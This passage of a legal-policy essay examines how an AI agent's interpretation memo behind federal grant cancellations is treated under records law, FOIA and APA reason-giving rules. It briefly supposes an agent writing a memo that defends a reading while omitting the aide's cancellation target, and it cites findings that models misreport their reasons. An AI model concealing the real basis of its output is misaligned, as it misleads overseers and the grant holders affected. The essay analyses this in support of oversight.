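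The question is worth keeping even if nobody answers it, because it shows that an official had a chance to decide. It also meets the regulations' test for when a working file is a record, because the agent sent it to an official for action and it contains information that may not be in any other document, such as the fact that 250 cancellations depended on the answer.

The official's answer is the most important of the four items and the easiest to lose. If Ruiz clicks "Reading A" in a window inside the AI tool, her answer may be saved only in the log, which the guidance doesn't automatically protect. If she answers by phone, someone has to write down what she decided. DOGE staff lost their Signal messages from the humanities review, and ASALH's *ACLS, AHA, and MLA File Motion for Summary Judgment* reports the grantees' allegation that using the app violated the Federal Records Act. An agency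 could guard against such losses by having the agent accept answers only through an official channel and copy them into the memo before acting.

### When the agency could destroy the memo

An agency may destroy a federal record only under a schedule, a list approved by the National Archives that specifies how long to keep each kind of record. If no schedule covers the interpretation memo, the agency has to keep it. The agency could still destroy the memo too soon if someone files it under a schedule meant for trivial documents.

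The 2026 guidance points agencies to two such categories for some AI records: transitory records, which an agency needs for less than 180 days and does not need for financial or legal obligations, and intermediary records, which it uses to create later records. A records officer could easily put the sample memo in either category, because it expires on 1 April, 27 days after the agent wrote it, and the agency uses it to produce the cancellation letters.

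But these descriptions leave out a condition in the schedule itself. In the National Archives' *General Records Schedule 5.2* (2023), neither category includes records that the agency needs "to initiate, sustain, evaluate, or provide evidence of decision-making". An intermediary record must also exist solely to create a later one. An interpretation memo is evidence of a decision, so it should not qualify as either. The Department of Energy's *General Records Schedule (GRS) 5.2* (2022), updated in August 2026, still states that records in these categories don't document significant decisions or actions. The guidance appears to be a loose summary of the rule, not a change to it. Still, a records officer with a question about AI will naturally turn to the guidance on AI and may never look up the schedule.

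Under the National Archives' *Frequently Asked Questions about GRS 5.2, Transitory and Intermediary Records* (2023), an agency may treat a spreadsheet as an intermediary record once it has incorporated the contents into a separate final document. The memo's annex listing the 250 disputed grants would not qualify, because under Reading A none of those grants appears in a letter. An early version of a document doesn't qualify either if it contains comments that show how the agency made a decision and the final version leaves them out. The agency should therefore keep version 1 of the memo after the agent writes version 2.

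If the memo is misfiled as a transitory record, the agency could destroy it very quickly. An agency may destroy a transitory record as soon as it no longer needs it for business, without waiting 180 days. For the grants, that could be 2 April. A lawsuit normally obliges an agency to keep relevant evidence, but the humanities grantees' organizations sued about a month after the letters went out, when the memo could already have been destroyed.

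The agency can prevent this with its own schedule for interpretation memos, which the National Archives would have to approve. The schedule should require the agency to keep each memo together with the question, the answer and the relevant log entries. A sensible minimum retention period would be six years after the last action under the memo, since that is the general time limit for suing the federal government.

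When a general schedule and an agency's own schedule cover the same records, the general schedule takes precedence. National Archives' *Frequently Asked Questions of Individual GRS Schedules* (2023) applies this rule to an agency that has a seven-year period for financial records where the general schedule sets six, although that particular item lets agencies keep records longer if they need them. An agency's schedule should therefore describe interpretation memos as evidence of decisions, which puts them outside the two short-lived categories. The agency can also set a fixed period for its transitory records, so that a misfiled memo would be kept for a while.

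### The Army's broader rule

The Army asked its staff to capture far more than the National Archives does. The U.S. Army's *Artificial Intelligence Compliance with Records Management, Privacy Protection, and Freedom of Information* (2025) requires the people responsible for each AI system to capture inputs, outputs, revisions and feedback. One stated reason is that AI could help people evade recordkeeping rules "on a large scale". Leonel Garciga, the Army's chief information officer, signed the policy, and the Army Publishing Directorate posted it on its website, dated 26 August 2025 (Edwards, 2025, *Army CIO Issues Guidance on AI Compliance With Records Management, FOIA*).

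The Army's policy can be read two ways. In one paragraph, the Army tells system owners to ensure that all user interactions, including prompts and AI-generated content, are "retained as official records". In the next, it tells them to identify which parts of an interaction qualify as official records and to document their reasons, which would be pointless if everything qualified. The Army probably wants owners to capture everything first and sort it later.

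For an agent, it is safer to capture everything first and discard the surplus later, because nobody knows in advance which log entries an investigator will want, and an agency cannot recover what it never captured. The drawback is volume. According to FedScoop's *Agencies can use some AI without creating records, memo says*, an official counted more than 3.4 million users of the government's discounted AI deals in May 2026. Keeping every exchange would be expensive, would accumulate personal information and could make the few important documents hard to find. An agency could reasonably capture a grants agent's whole log, keep the memo and its attachments for years, and discard the rest on a shorter schedule.

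The Army's policy focuses on user interactions and, like the National Archives' guidance, doesn't mention agents that act between prompts. Staff may also ignore the policy. When the National Archives inspected Army recordkeeping in 2023, it found that support for records management was eroding. Several senior leaders said records management was not a pressing concern because AI would solve its problems.

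### When the order comes from the White House

If the grants order came from the President, the agency's copy would still be a federal record, because an agency can "receive" a document from anywhere. Evidence of what the President meant might exist only in the White House, where the Presidential Records Act of 1978 applies instead. The Act makes the official papers of the President, the Vice President and their staffs public property and requires the President to preserve them. The Trump administration has argued since April 2026 that the Act is unconstitutional.

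*American Historical Association v. Trump* (U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, 2026) recounts the dispute. On 1 April, the Office of Legal Counsel (OLC) concluded that the Act violated the separation of powers and that Congress had no power to pass it. The next day, the White House counsel told staff to continue preserving their work, but to keep text messages only if they were the sole record of a decision or action, or contained unique information. Groups of historians, journalists and watchdogs sued. According to DRG News (2026), the plaintiffs in the historians' suit accused OLC of defying Supreme Court precedent. In 1977, the Court had upheld a similar law about Richard Nixon's papers. OLC had already argued in its opinion that the earlier law was narrower and responded to the Watergate emergency and, as a fallback, that the Court had decided the case wrongly.

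Judge John Bates ruled on 20 May that the Presidential Records Act is probably constitutional. He reasoned that Congress can declare future presidential papers federal property, and that the burden of complying cannot be unbearable, since Presidents had complied for almost 50 years and the new White House guidance imposed similar duties. According to *Judge Grants Emergency Order Blocking Trump Administration From Disregarding Presidential Records Act* (2026), by American Oversight, one of the plaintiffs, his order binds the White House Office, the National Security Council, the U.S. DOGE Service and the President's advisers. Bates did not direct it at the President or Vice President personally.

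The Justice Department appealed, arguing that the Act intrudes on executive power by requiring the preservation of so many documents, and that advisers may be less honest with a President if they know their words will be kept (Foretek, 2026, *DOJ Says Records Act Chills 'Candid' White House Advice*). But John Bellinger, a legal adviser to George W. Bush's National Security Council, says in KJZZ's *Do Americans own the president's papers?* (2026) that he and his colleagues needed Bill Clinton's papers to learn what Clinton had discussed with foreign leaders. An agency trying to interpret a predecessor's order would have a similar need. At the argument on 16 October, the appeals judges pressed the government's lawyer to identify a limit on the President's power over his papers, but they did not announce a decision that day (Foretek, 2026, *DC Circ. Questions Trump Records Ownership Claim*).

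A government victory would not release agencies from the Federal Records Act. OLC's fallback argument depends on a difference between the President and agencies that Congress created, so agencies could not rely on it. But an answer's legal protection could depend on where it is kept. Suppose Ruiz asks a White House aide whether the President wanted silent abstracts to count. If the aide emails her a reply, her copy is a federal record whatever the appeals court decides. If the aide explains the President's view only in a text to a White House colleague, the Presidential Records Act may be the only law that protects that text. Ruiz should therefore ask for the reply at her agency address, and the agent should copy it into the memo word for word.

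## Who can see the memo

An agency could keep the memo for six years without showing it to anyone. A university that wants to know why it lost its grant would usually have to request the memo under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), the 1966 law that lets anyone ask a federal agency for documents. The agency must hand over its "agency records" unless one of nine exemptions applies. As of September 2026, no court had published a decision applying FOIA or a state equivalent to officials' chatbot exchanges, according to the Colorado Freedom of Information Coalition's *Are the government’s conversations with AI accessible under public records laws* (2026). The rest of this section's discussion of an agent's memo is therefore inference from older cases about tax rulings, diabetes data and browsing histories.

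### What counts as an agency record

FOIA does not define "agency records", so the Supreme Court set a test in *Department of Justice v. Tax Analysts* (1989). A document qualifies if the agency created or obtained it and controls it when the request arrives. In that case, a publisher wanted copies of court decisions that the Justice Department had received in tax lawsuits. The Court held that they were agency records even though judges had written them. An agency is therefore unlikely to defeat a request by arguing that software wrote the memo.

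The Federal Records Act covers documents that are worth keeping, while FOIA applies to documents the agency has at the time of a request. Someone can therefore request a trivial draft that the agency could have destroyed the day before, but FOIA does little for a requester if the agency has already destroyed an important memo or never wrote one.

Control is the harder part of the test. In *Cause of Action Institute v. Office of Management and Budget* (2021), a nonprofit sought about six months of browsing histories from OMB's director, the agriculture secretary and two other officials. The federal appeals court in Washington weighed four factors: whether the agency meant to keep control of the histories, whether it could use and dispose of them freely, whether its personnel had read or relied on them, and how far it had integrated them into its files. The agencies let employees delete most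 of their histories, routine updates could wipe them, and nobody had consulted them. The court held that the histories were not agency records. Judge Neomi Rao wrote for the court that actual use is often the decisive factor, and that being able to look at a document is not the same as using it.

If Dana Ruiz reads the memo in the grants file before she chooses a reading, it should pass this test easily. An unread memo is less certain to pass. The agency would have ordered the agent to write it, barred anyone from deleting it and filed it with the grants, so three of the four factors would favor disclosure. But the trial judge in the browsing case also found three factors in the requester's favor, and still ruled for the agencies because nobody had read the histories. The university could answer that the agency relied on the memo when its agent sent letters based on it. The burden of proof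 would also help the university, since the agency has to show that a document is not an agency record.

A memo that only the vendor holds is harder to get. In *Forsham v. Harris* (1980), researchers with federal funding had collected data on diabetes treatments. The government had a right to obtain the data but had never exercised it, and the Supreme Court held that the data were not agency records. If a contract allows an agency to download its agent's memos but the agency never does, the memos might not be agency records either.

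There are two ways around *Forsham*. The appeals court in Washington has treated a contractor's data as agency records where the agency kept close control over them, partly by forbidding the contractor to disclose them. And since 2007 FOIA has covered information that a contractor maintains for an agency "for the purposes of records management". That should cover memos held by a vendor hired to store them, but may not cover memos that a vendor simply never deleted. The National Law Review predicts that export rights, retention settings and actual use will matter in disputes over chatbot records. It also notes that work emails in a private account can still be subject to FOIA, so Ruiz could not put her answer beyond the law's reach just by sending it from her own phone.

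### Secret advice and secret law

Even if the memo is an agency record, the agency may try to withhold it under Exemption 5, which covers internal documents that a private party could not obtain in a lawsuit against the agency. These include documents protected by the deliberative process privilege, which covers advice and opinions that come before a decision.

Another part of FOIA, by contrast, aims to stop agencies from governing people by rules those people can't see. Under 5 U.S.C. 552(a)(2), agencies must make available, without waiting for a request, instructions to staff that affect the public and the policies and interpretations they have "adopted" but not published in the Federal Register. An agency may not rely on such an interpretation as precedent against someone unless it has published the interpretation or that person had timely notice of its terms.

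The leading case on when an agency memo counts as law rather than advice is *NLRB v. Sears, Roebuck & Co.* (1975). The general counsel of the National Labor Relations Board decided whether to bring complaints of unfair labor practices, and his office explained its decisions in memos to regional staff. Sears, the retailer, asked for the memos. The Supreme Court ordered the release of those explaining decisions not to bring a complaint, because those decisions ended the matter. Memos directing staff to file a complaint could stay private, because the case then went on to the Board. The Court reasoned that disclosure after a decision does less damage to frank advice, and that the public has a strong interest in the reasons an agency acted on. It added that advice loses its protection if the agency expressly adopts it.

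Courts have applied this distinction to OLC opinions. In *National Council of La Raza v. Department of Justice* (2005), the appeals court in New York ordered the release of an opinion on whether local police could enforce immigration law, because the Justice Department had repeatedly cited it in public to justify a new policy. In *Electronic Frontier Foundation v. Department of Justice* (2014), the appeals court in Washington let the department withhold an opinion about the FBI's access to phone records. The court said that OLC had no authority to set the FBI's policy and that the FBI had not adopted the opinion.

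### When the agent's advice becomes the agency's interpretation

On 5 March the sample memo is advice, because Ruiz has not yet chosen a reading. If she then writes "I adopt the memo's reading and its reasons", the memo becomes the agency's interpretation, and the agency should have to disclose it.

Ruiz may well adopt only the memo's conclusion, and the court in *La Raza* distinguished relying on a document's conclusion from relying on its analysis. A form that makes her choose first and give her own reason makes it more likely that she adopts only the conclusion. Her choice and reason would then be the adopted interpretation, while the agent's argument that an abstract is only a summary might remain protected advice. The university would still learn the test and her reason for it, which is most of what it needs.

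If the agent acts on Reading A and nobody signs anything, the agency could cite the FBI case and argue that an agent, like OLC, has no authority to make policy, so its memo can never be more than advice. The readings that no official had checked would then, perversely, be the easiest to keep secret. The comparison is also strained, because the FBI was free to ignore OLC's opinion, while the agent's reading decides which grant holders receive letters.

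The Supreme Court's more recent approach favors disclosure here. In *U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service v. Sierra Club* (2021), the Court asked whether the agency treated a document as its settled position. It protected draft opinions about a proposed rule's effect on endangered species because the agency was still working on them, but warned that the privilege would not protect a final decision disguised as a draft. An agency that has cancelled 90 grants based on an interpretation has surely settled on that interpretation, at least for those grants.

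Officials can be tempted to label finished documents as drafts. Lauren Harper, who writes about government secrecy for the Freedom of the Press Foundation, reports that the Homeland Security Department's FOIA chief told officials to keep signed, completed privacy assessments in "draft" status. A memo permanently marked "draft" on every page would raise the suspicion that it, too, was really finished.

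The humanities ruling, also discussed in *A Judicial Wake-Up Call on Government by AI* (Ascher, 2026), offers requesters another argument because it treated the ChatGPT labels that DOGE adopted as the government's own. The ruling concerned constitutional responsibility, so it does not bind a judge applying Exemption 5. Still, it would be odd to treat a text as the government's own when a grantee sues but as advice when she asks to read it.

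### Whether software needs privacy to be frank

Courts protect advice mainly because officials will be less candid if they expect their remarks to appear in a newspaper. An AI agent has no reputation to lose. If it writes that the agency head's short deadline counts against Reading A, it will write the same thing next time, even if a journalist has seen the first memo.

So the main reason for the privilege does not apply here, but courts have given others. Releasing advice early can reveal a policy before the agency has settled it, and can mislead people about why the agency acted. Releasing a machine's draft could do both. If the agency released the sample memo on 5 March, 250 grant holders might start dismissing staff over cancellations that never happened.

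The memo also includes text written by people, such as Ruiz's questions, the chief of staff's answers and any prompt an official wrote, which may reveal what they were thinking. This text has a better claim to protection than the agent's own. Since 2016 an agency relying on Exemption 5 has also had to reasonably foresee that disclosure would harm an interest the exemption protects. An agency could probably show this for an official's tentative question, but it would struggle to show that publishing one memo would make the agent's later memos less candid.

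Kentucky's attorney general took a different approach to chatbots under state law. After a reporter asked for the ChatGPT histories of the Louisville mayor's office, the attorney general's *25-ORD-365* (2025) upheld the city's refusal, treating employees' prompts as notes and ChatGPT's replies as preliminary drafts. The replies counted as drafts because city policy required a human to review all of them, so none could record the city's final action. A footnote leaves open whether a reply could do so without such a policy.

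A Kentucky Law Journal article, *"Preliminary" by Policy?*, calls the ruling doctrinally sound and compares it with the federal privilege. The ruling makes sense for a speech or a report, because the public eventually gets a finished document containing whatever the city retained from the draft. But an interpretation memo leads to a cancellation letter that may never mention the interpretation, so the ruling works badly there. Under the Kentucky reasoning, requiring Ruiz to review every memo could keep all of them secret, including those she approved without reading.

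### Requests for prompts and outputs

Democracy Forward's *Using AI for Governance and Personnel Decisions* describes the largest known effort to obtain this kind of material from federal agencies. The group, which often sues the Trump administration, has sent dozens of requests to more than 15 agencies, asking for, among other things, the instructions officials gave AI systems and the recommendations the systems produced. It sued the Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) and the State Department in June 2025. Later that year it sued the Office of Personnel Management, the General Services Administration (GSA), HUD and OMB, seeking all inputs to and outputs from AI systems used on public comments or on repealing and rewriting regulations.

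In their answer to the second suit, the U.S. Office of Personnel Management (2026) and the other agencies admitted that they had not decided any of the requests when the group sued. They denied breaking the law, invoked FOIA's exemptions without naming one, and argued that the requests might be too burdensome or too vague to process. There is no known ruling on whether the prompts and outputs are agency records. The burden argument has some force against a request for all of a system's inputs and outputs, but it would be harder to make against a request for one dated memo. Requiring memos could therefore make FOIA requests easier for both sides.

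Democracy Forward has obtained documents from three agencies. The Department of Veterans Affairs released records confirming that it used AI to repeal guidance, and GSA released a guide telling agencies to have AI sort documents by the administration's priorities. The most revealing documents came from HUD. FedScoop's *DOGE pitched AI-fueled ‘regulation extermination’ tool to HUD* reports that they describe SweetREX, a tool meant to analyze every HUD regulation and recommend keeping it, deleting it or deleting part of it. The instructions to staff made elimination "the default case" and required anyone who disagreed to explain why in writing. It is unclear whether HUD has changed any rule based on the tool's recommendations.

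That instruction comes close to an interpretation memo. It explains how DOGE wanted staff to apply the vague goal of removing rules that "may represent potential overreach", and it settles who bears the burden when the answer is doubtful. HUD released it but, by Harper's account, withheld more than 100 other documents about its use of AI, claiming that prompts and "deliberative AI input" fell under Exemption 5. It also claimed a separate privilege for presidential communications for some of them. Harper objects that an agency could then hide any policy by running it through a chatbot. Her objection is strongest for prompts that set the test that staff later applied. A prompt that an official tried once and abandoned looks much more like ordinary advice.

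State and local governments vary widely in whether they release chatbot records. The Texas transportation department released many of its employees' conversations with ChatGPT. Records from two Washington cities showed that half of a letter from Bellingham's mayor, seeking state money for a Native American tribe, came word for word from the chatbot. Colorado Springs refused to release its mayor's chats. The UNC School of Government, which advises North Carolina officials, takes the view in *The Intersection of Artificial Intelligence and the Public Records Act* that prompts and outputs are open to the public there unless an exception applies.

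A Pennsylvania case made a more useful distinction. The public broadcaster WITF had asked more than two dozen state agencies for ChatGPT logs, and the governor's office refused. In early 2026 the state's open records agency ruled that chats employees had kept to themselves were exempt as personal working papers, but that the state could not withhold chats on that ground if employees had shared them or others had reviewed them in a pilot program. According to WPSU's *Public access to Pennsylvania officials’ AI conversations may be limited* (2026), many conversations will probably stay private as a result. An interpretation memo would be hard to withhold on that ground, since it is written for someone else to read.

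In Britain, New Scientist obtained some of the ChatGPT queries of Peter Kyle, then technology secretary. His department withheld the full history in February 2025. City AM's *Tech secretary Peter Kyle asks ChatGPT about UK businesses, AI and podcasts* reports that the department objected to releasing personal prompts, so the magazine asked for only those Kyle had made "in an official capacity" and got them. Most were harmless, such as why small businesses were slow to adopt AI, which podcasts he should appear on, and what "quantum" meant. The New World's *Will this stop politicians from using AI?* reports that British ministers' search histories had stayed private on the grounds that a search creates no new information, but a chatbot creates new text when it answers.

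When someone requested records of AI chats from the Scottish Government, it replied that it had none to release because it logs attempts to reach AI websites but not the questions or answers.

### Reasons to keep a memo private

The most serious objection, which the Scottish reply points to, is that officials who expect disclosure will stop creating records. Ruiz might answer the agent by phone, or ask for the memo only after she has made up her mind. This is hard to test because nobody can count the notes officials didn't write. A House of Commons committee that reviewed Britain's law in 2012 heard many such warnings but could not conclude with any certainty that disclosure had made officials less frank.

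The duty to write the memo weakens the objection somewhat. An official can decide not to send an email, but the agent must complete the memo before it acts, and it can refuse answers that aren't in writing. A subtler evasion is more likely, because publication may make the people who configure the agent timid. An agency embarrassed by one published memo could instruct its agent to leave out arguments against the chosen reading, and later memos would then be tidy but useless.

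Memos about enforcement raise a different problem, because publishing them can show people how to avoid detection. Suppose an agent looking for benefit fraud interprets "suspicious" as more than three changes of address in a year. If the agency publishes that, a careful fraudster can avoid being flagged by stopping at three. Exemption 7(E) lets agencies withhold law enforcement techniques and guidelines when disclosure could help people evade the law. Agencies can still withhold less than some would like, because the Supreme Court ruled in 2011 that another exemption, for internal personnel rules, does not cover manuals merely because readers could exploit them.

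People could game the grants order too. If the agency published Reading B, every applicant would add a sentence to the abstract naming a priority. But that is mainly a reason to doubt Reading B, since a test that applicants can pass by adding one sentence doesn't measure what the grants do. Applicants who respond to Reading A by proposing projects on listed subjects are doing what the agency wants. An agency can reasonably hide how it detects cheating, but it has a much weaker case for hiding what it requires of honest people.

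Personal information is easier to handle. The hard case in a memo about benefits might describe a family in enough detail for neighbors to recognize them. Exemption 6 protects personal privacy, and FOIA requires the agency to release whatever it can reasonably separate from the protected parts. The agent could help by putting anything about individuals in an annex.

### Partial, delayed and restricted access

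Releasing the memo only on request is a poor way to inform the people a reading affects. In *Pacing FOIA’s Frontier*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Adam Marshall reports that agencies received a record 1.7 million requests in the 2025 fiscal year and that the Education Department took an average of 171 days to complete a simple one. At that rate, a university that asked for the memo on 2 April would not see it until at least 20 September. A lawsuit might not get the memo published, because appeals courts disagree about whether a judge can order an agency to publish an interpretation or only to give it to the person who sued.

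The agency could instead choose in advance how much to release.

| Arrangement | What a grant holder learns | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Whole memo, published with the letters | Both readings, the reasons and the official's name | Exposes tentative remarks, and enforcement methods in some cases |
| Whole memo, published a year later | The same, but probably after the deadline for an appeal | Useful mainly to historians and reporters |
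| Summary, published with the letters | The test the agency applied | The agency could leave out the reading it rejected |
| Inspector general or congressional committee only | Nothing, unless they publish a report | An inspector can be dismissed, and the majority party largely decides what a committee investigates |

The agency could delay releasing an enforcement memo until the operation is over. An inspector general should be able to see every memo immediately, since somebody needs to check whether the agency is labeling ordinary rules as enforcement secrets. Congress can review a classified memo that nobody else may read. Neither kind of oversight would help a university that has 30 days to appeal.

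For the grants, a summary made of quotations would work best. The agency would copy the ambiguous term, the possible readings, the official's choice and her name from the memo into each letter, and give the rest to anyone who asks. Copying leaves less room for a flattering paraphrase, and the letter would give the grant holder notice of the interpretation.

If Ruiz chose Reading B, the scholar studying river floods would receive a letter explaining that the agency had cancelled her grant because its abstract names no priority. She would also learn from the letter that Ruiz had chosen this test on 9 March over one based only on the project's subject. She could reply the same day that flooding is on the list.

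## Whether the memo can serve as the agency's reasons

If the agency ignores the scholar who writes back about her river study, she may go to court. The judge would ask whether the agency had a good enough reason for cancelling her grant, and the agency's lawyers might offer the interpretation memo. The memo would be only part of an answer, because it explains how the agency read an order but not why the agency ended her project.

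### What US law requires

The Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 (APA) requires courts to set aside agency decisions that are "arbitrary" or "capricious". Four Supreme Court rulings explain most of what this standard requires of an agency's reasons.

In *SEC v. Chenery Corp* (1943), the U.S. Supreme Court reviewed a Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) decision about managers of a holding company who had bought its preferred stock during a reorganization. The SEC had refused to let them exchange the stock on the same terms as other holders because, it said, earlier court decisions forbade them to profit in this way. The Court found that those decisions did not forbid it. It would not consider whether the SEC's own expertise could have justified the refusal, because the SEC had not relied on that expertise. The SEC then cited its expertise to reach the same result, and the Court upheld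 it in the second *SEC v. Chenery Corp* (1947).

Stack points out in *The Constitutional Foundations of Chenery* that courts uphold statutes on grounds Congress never stated, and affirm lower courts that reached the right result for the wrong reason. He argues that the stricter rule for agencies reflects more than distrust of their lawyers. In his view, Congress delegates power to accountable officials, so those officials have to embrace the grounds for using it.

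*Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983) requires a rational connection between the facts an agency found and the choice it made. The government had dropped a rule requiring airbags or automatic seatbelts because it expected drivers to detach the belts. The Court held that it was arbitrary to do so without considering a requirement for airbags alone. *Remedial Discretion and Judicial Supremacy* quotes the ruling's other examples of arbitrary action: an agency relies on factors Congress did not intend it to consider, contradicts the evidence, or gives an explanation too implausible to be attributed to expertise.

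In 2017 Elaine Duke, the acting homeland security secretary, ended a program that gave work permits and protection from deportation to people who had come to the US as children. She relied on the Attorney General's view that the program was illegal. Nine months later her successor wrote a memo with further reasons. In *Department of Homeland Security v. Regents of the University of California* (2020), the U.S. Supreme Court refused to consider those further reasons. It found Duke's own explanation inadequate because she had not considered keeping the protection from deportation without the work permits, or how far people had come to rely on the program. The Center for Progressive Reform, a policy research group, explains that an agency may elaborate a little on its first explanation, but must start again if it wants to give new reasons.

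A reason can also be timely and sensible but false. In *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), the commerce secretary said he was adding a citizenship question to the census to help the Justice Department enforce voting rights law. The evidence showed that he had wanted the question much earlier and had looked for a department to request it. The Court sent the decision back, insisting on "genuine justifications for important decisions" in a passage that McMahon quotes in the humanities case.

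A separate provision, 5 U.S.C. 555(e), requires an agency to briefly state its grounds when it denies a written application or request made in connection with an agency proceeding. The agency can omit the statement if it is affirming an earlier denial or if the denial explains itself. Cancelling a grant is not clearly a denial, since the scholar had not asked for anything. But if she then asks the agency to restore the grant, a refusal probably is a denial.

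### Explaining the order and explaining the cancellation

To defend the cancellation, the agency has to show that the order covers grants whose abstracts name no priority, that her abstract names none, and that this omission is a sensible ground for ending a grant, given the statute, the grant terms and what she stands to lose. The memo argues only the first point. Its annex lists her grant among the 250, but an interpretation of the order isn't evidence about any particular grant, so someone still has to check her abstract. The outcome of the dispute would probably depend on whether the omission is a sensible ground, which the memo barely discusses.

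The humanities letters conflated these questions. One version, which McMahon reproduces, cited the agency's priorities but also stated that the recipient's grant "materially fails to comply with the terms and conditions" of the grant agreement. That is a factual claim about the recipient, and McMahon found that DOGE had made no such findings. Even a careful definition of a DEI grant would not have supplied them, because a grantee can study a disfavored subject and still comply with every term of the agreement.

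The agency also cannot rely on the order itself for its reasons. The Attorney General's legal opinion bound Duke, but the Court still expected her to explain the choices the opinion left open. Similarly, the order to "cancel grants that do not serve our priorities" may bind Ruiz, but it leaves open how to treat silent abstracts, and the agency has to give a reason for how it treated them.

The difference between the two explanations may determine which court hears the case. In an August 2025 emergency ruling on health research grants, the Supreme Court split such lawsuits between two courts. Justice Barrett's controlling opinion sent challenges to the terminations themselves toward the Court of Federal Claims, which handles contract disputes with the government, but left the district court to hear a challenge to the agency's guidance on which grants to end. A reading that Ruiz signs and applies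 to 250 grants looks a lot like guidance. The scholar might therefore be able to challenge Reading B as arbitrary in district court but have to seek her money in the Court of Federal Claims. However, the ruling was preliminary, and no court has applied it to such a memo.

McMahon kept the humanities case because the grantees relied on the Constitution and on limits to DOGE's authority, not on their contracts. But she had earlier declined to order the agency to pay out the grants because she believed only the other court could order that, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Authors Guild v. National Endowment for the Humanities*.

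### The memo under each rule

The memo does best under *Chenery*. If Ruiz adopted Reading B and her reasons before the letters went out, the agency's lawyers could not argue a year later that the river study had also missed a reporting deadline. An honest agency also benefits, because it can prove that it had its reasons before it acted.

Under *State Farm*, the memo helps the agency because it names an alternative and counts the grants that depend on the choice. But a candid memo can also make the agency lose. In the sample memo, the agent admits that it did not consult the full applications, and the hard case is a study on a listed subject that Reading B would cancel. If Ruiz chose Reading B anyway, the scholar's lawyer would quote both entries to show that the agency had contradicted its own evidence. A cautious agency lawyer might therefore want a less detailed memo. That would be risky,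 because the agency lost *State Farm*, the airbag case, by ignoring an obvious alternative.

*Regents* exposes a larger gap. The memo compares readings of the order, but a court might also expect the agency to have considered milder policies, such as giving grant holders two weeks to correct their abstracts or letting each grant run to the end of its budget year. The memo also has no entry for what people did in reliance on their grants. The humanities plaintiffs had relied heavily on theirs. Elizabeth Kadetsky, who was writing a book, told the court that her $60,000 grant required her to take a year's leave from her university. DOGE cancelled the grant before the year began. Another scholar alleged that his grant barred him from teaching and so left him with no other income. An agency that wants the memo to double as its reasons should add one entry on reliance and another on less drastic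 options.

On its own, the memo is nearly useless for applying the census ruling, because it can omit the agency's real reason. Suppose the agency head had decided in February to save the money from 340 grants, and an aide told the agent to find a reading that cancelled at least 300. The agent could write a memo defending Reading B without mentioning that target. The target would appear only in the aide's instruction, so a court needs the prompts as well as the memo.

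The requirement to give a brief statement of grounds is much easier to satisfy. "We cancelled your grant because its abstract names no published priority" would probably be enough for section 555(e), though it might still be a bad reason under *State Farm*.

### When the agent's reasons become the agency's

Senior officials seldom write their own explanations. In *Morgan v. United States* (1936), the Supreme Court held that "the one who decides must hear", but it allowed subordinates to sift and summarize the evidence first. By that standard, Ruiz can adopt a memo she did not write if she considers it before deciding. A signed sentence such as "I choose Reading B for the reasons in part 6" would be enough. If she chooses a reading and gives her own reason, a court will review her reason rather than the memo's.

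Suppose the agent finishes its memo on 5 March, the letters go out on 10 March and Ruiz signs on 2 April. The reasons predate the decision, but they were not yet the agency's reasons when it acted. A court following *Regents* could treat her signature as a late justification. Justice Kavanaugh argued in that case that the rule against late justifications should exclude only lawyers' arguments in litigation, not an agency's own later explanation, but the majority disagreed. The safer course would be to withdraw the letters and decide again.

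If nobody signs, the agency must either claim the agent's reasons as its own and explain who gave software the authority to decide, or disclaim them and leave 250 cancellations without reasons.

Some scholars argue that officials should not adopt AI-written reasons, even by signing them. Pasquale and Malgieri argued in 2023 that due process requires grounds that people can understand, and that a system built to predict the next word cannot reliably identify them. They were concerned mainly with software that decides a claim by comparing its wording with past claims. A chatbot asked to justify the result would imitate the explanations people wrote for similar cases. *Potentials and Challenges of Large Language Models (LLMs)* is more permissive, and holds that an administration can sometimes meet its duty to give reasons with text from a model. It stresses human oversight and calls for designers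 to build systems that officials can actually oversee.

In a post on *Notice & Comment*, a blog of the Yale Journal on Regulation, Coglianese describes asking a chatbot about the federal limit on ozone, which is 70 parts per billion. The chatbot confidently recommended 60 and gave plausible reasons, which it could do partly because so much about ozone is already online. If the head of the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) copied those reasons into a decision, they would be official and timely, but a court could not tell from the text whether anyone at the agency had weighed the science.

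Adopting the memo is somewhat easier to defend here than in the ozone case, because Ruiz doesn't need to master a scientific literature to choose between two readings of an eight-word order, and she can check the agent's argument in a few minutes. The experiments on faithfulness show that models often misreport their reasons. The Regulatory Review's *AI as “Arbitrary” Intelligence* (2026) argues that existing doctrine may not be able to handle that unreliability, because scholars have assumed that the decision-makers under review are human. Much of the problem goes away if a human really does make the decision.

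Many small decisions don't need this much care. AUSPUBLAW's *Reason-Giving Without Reasoners* (2025) gives the example of a driver filmed passing a red light, where a simple description from a computer is enough explanation.

### What reaches the judge

A court reviews an agency's decision on the "administrative record", the file the agency assembles for the case. McMahon, quoting an earlier case, defines the whole record as everything that agency decision-makers "directly or indirectly considered". Judges normally presume that the agency has assembled the record properly. They rarely let a challenger question officials about their thinking, and require strong evidence of bad faith before they do. The federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., also lets agencies leave deliberative documents, such as staff advice, out of the record without listing them.

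Whether the memo belongs in the file therefore depends on what Ruiz did with it. If she adopted it, it is the agency's explanation and belongs in the record. If she read it and wrote her own reasons, the agency could call it staff advice and leave it out, but the count of 250 grants and the list of abstracts should still go in because she considered those facts. If she never opened it, the agency might argue that no decision-maker had considered it. But without the memo, the file would contain almost nothing to support the cancellations, so the agency would have a strong incentive to include it.

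The humanities litigation shows how hard it can be to obtain the rest. In *The Authors Guild v. National Endowment for the Humanities*, McMahon (2025) found the government's first record incomplete and ordered a search of the files of everyone who had contributed to the decision "in any manner", including messages on any app. An order that broad would also require the government to hand over an agent's prompts and drafts, but she issued it only because the government had not searched in good faith the first time.

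The government then withheld or blacked out hundreds of documents. The two sides still disputed 96 of them when McMahon (2026) ruled in *The Authors Guild v. National Endowment for the Humanities*, and she ordered the release of all 96. She held that the privilege for internal deliberations does not apply when a lawsuit is about why the government acted. In one of the emails, the agency's leaders acknowledged to DOGE that certain grants had received no individual analysis. For a scholar trying to show that nobody examined her project, such an admission would be stronger evidence than any memo. Other judges may be less willing to order disclosure, because an ordinary claim that a decision was unreasonable does not depend on anyone's motives.

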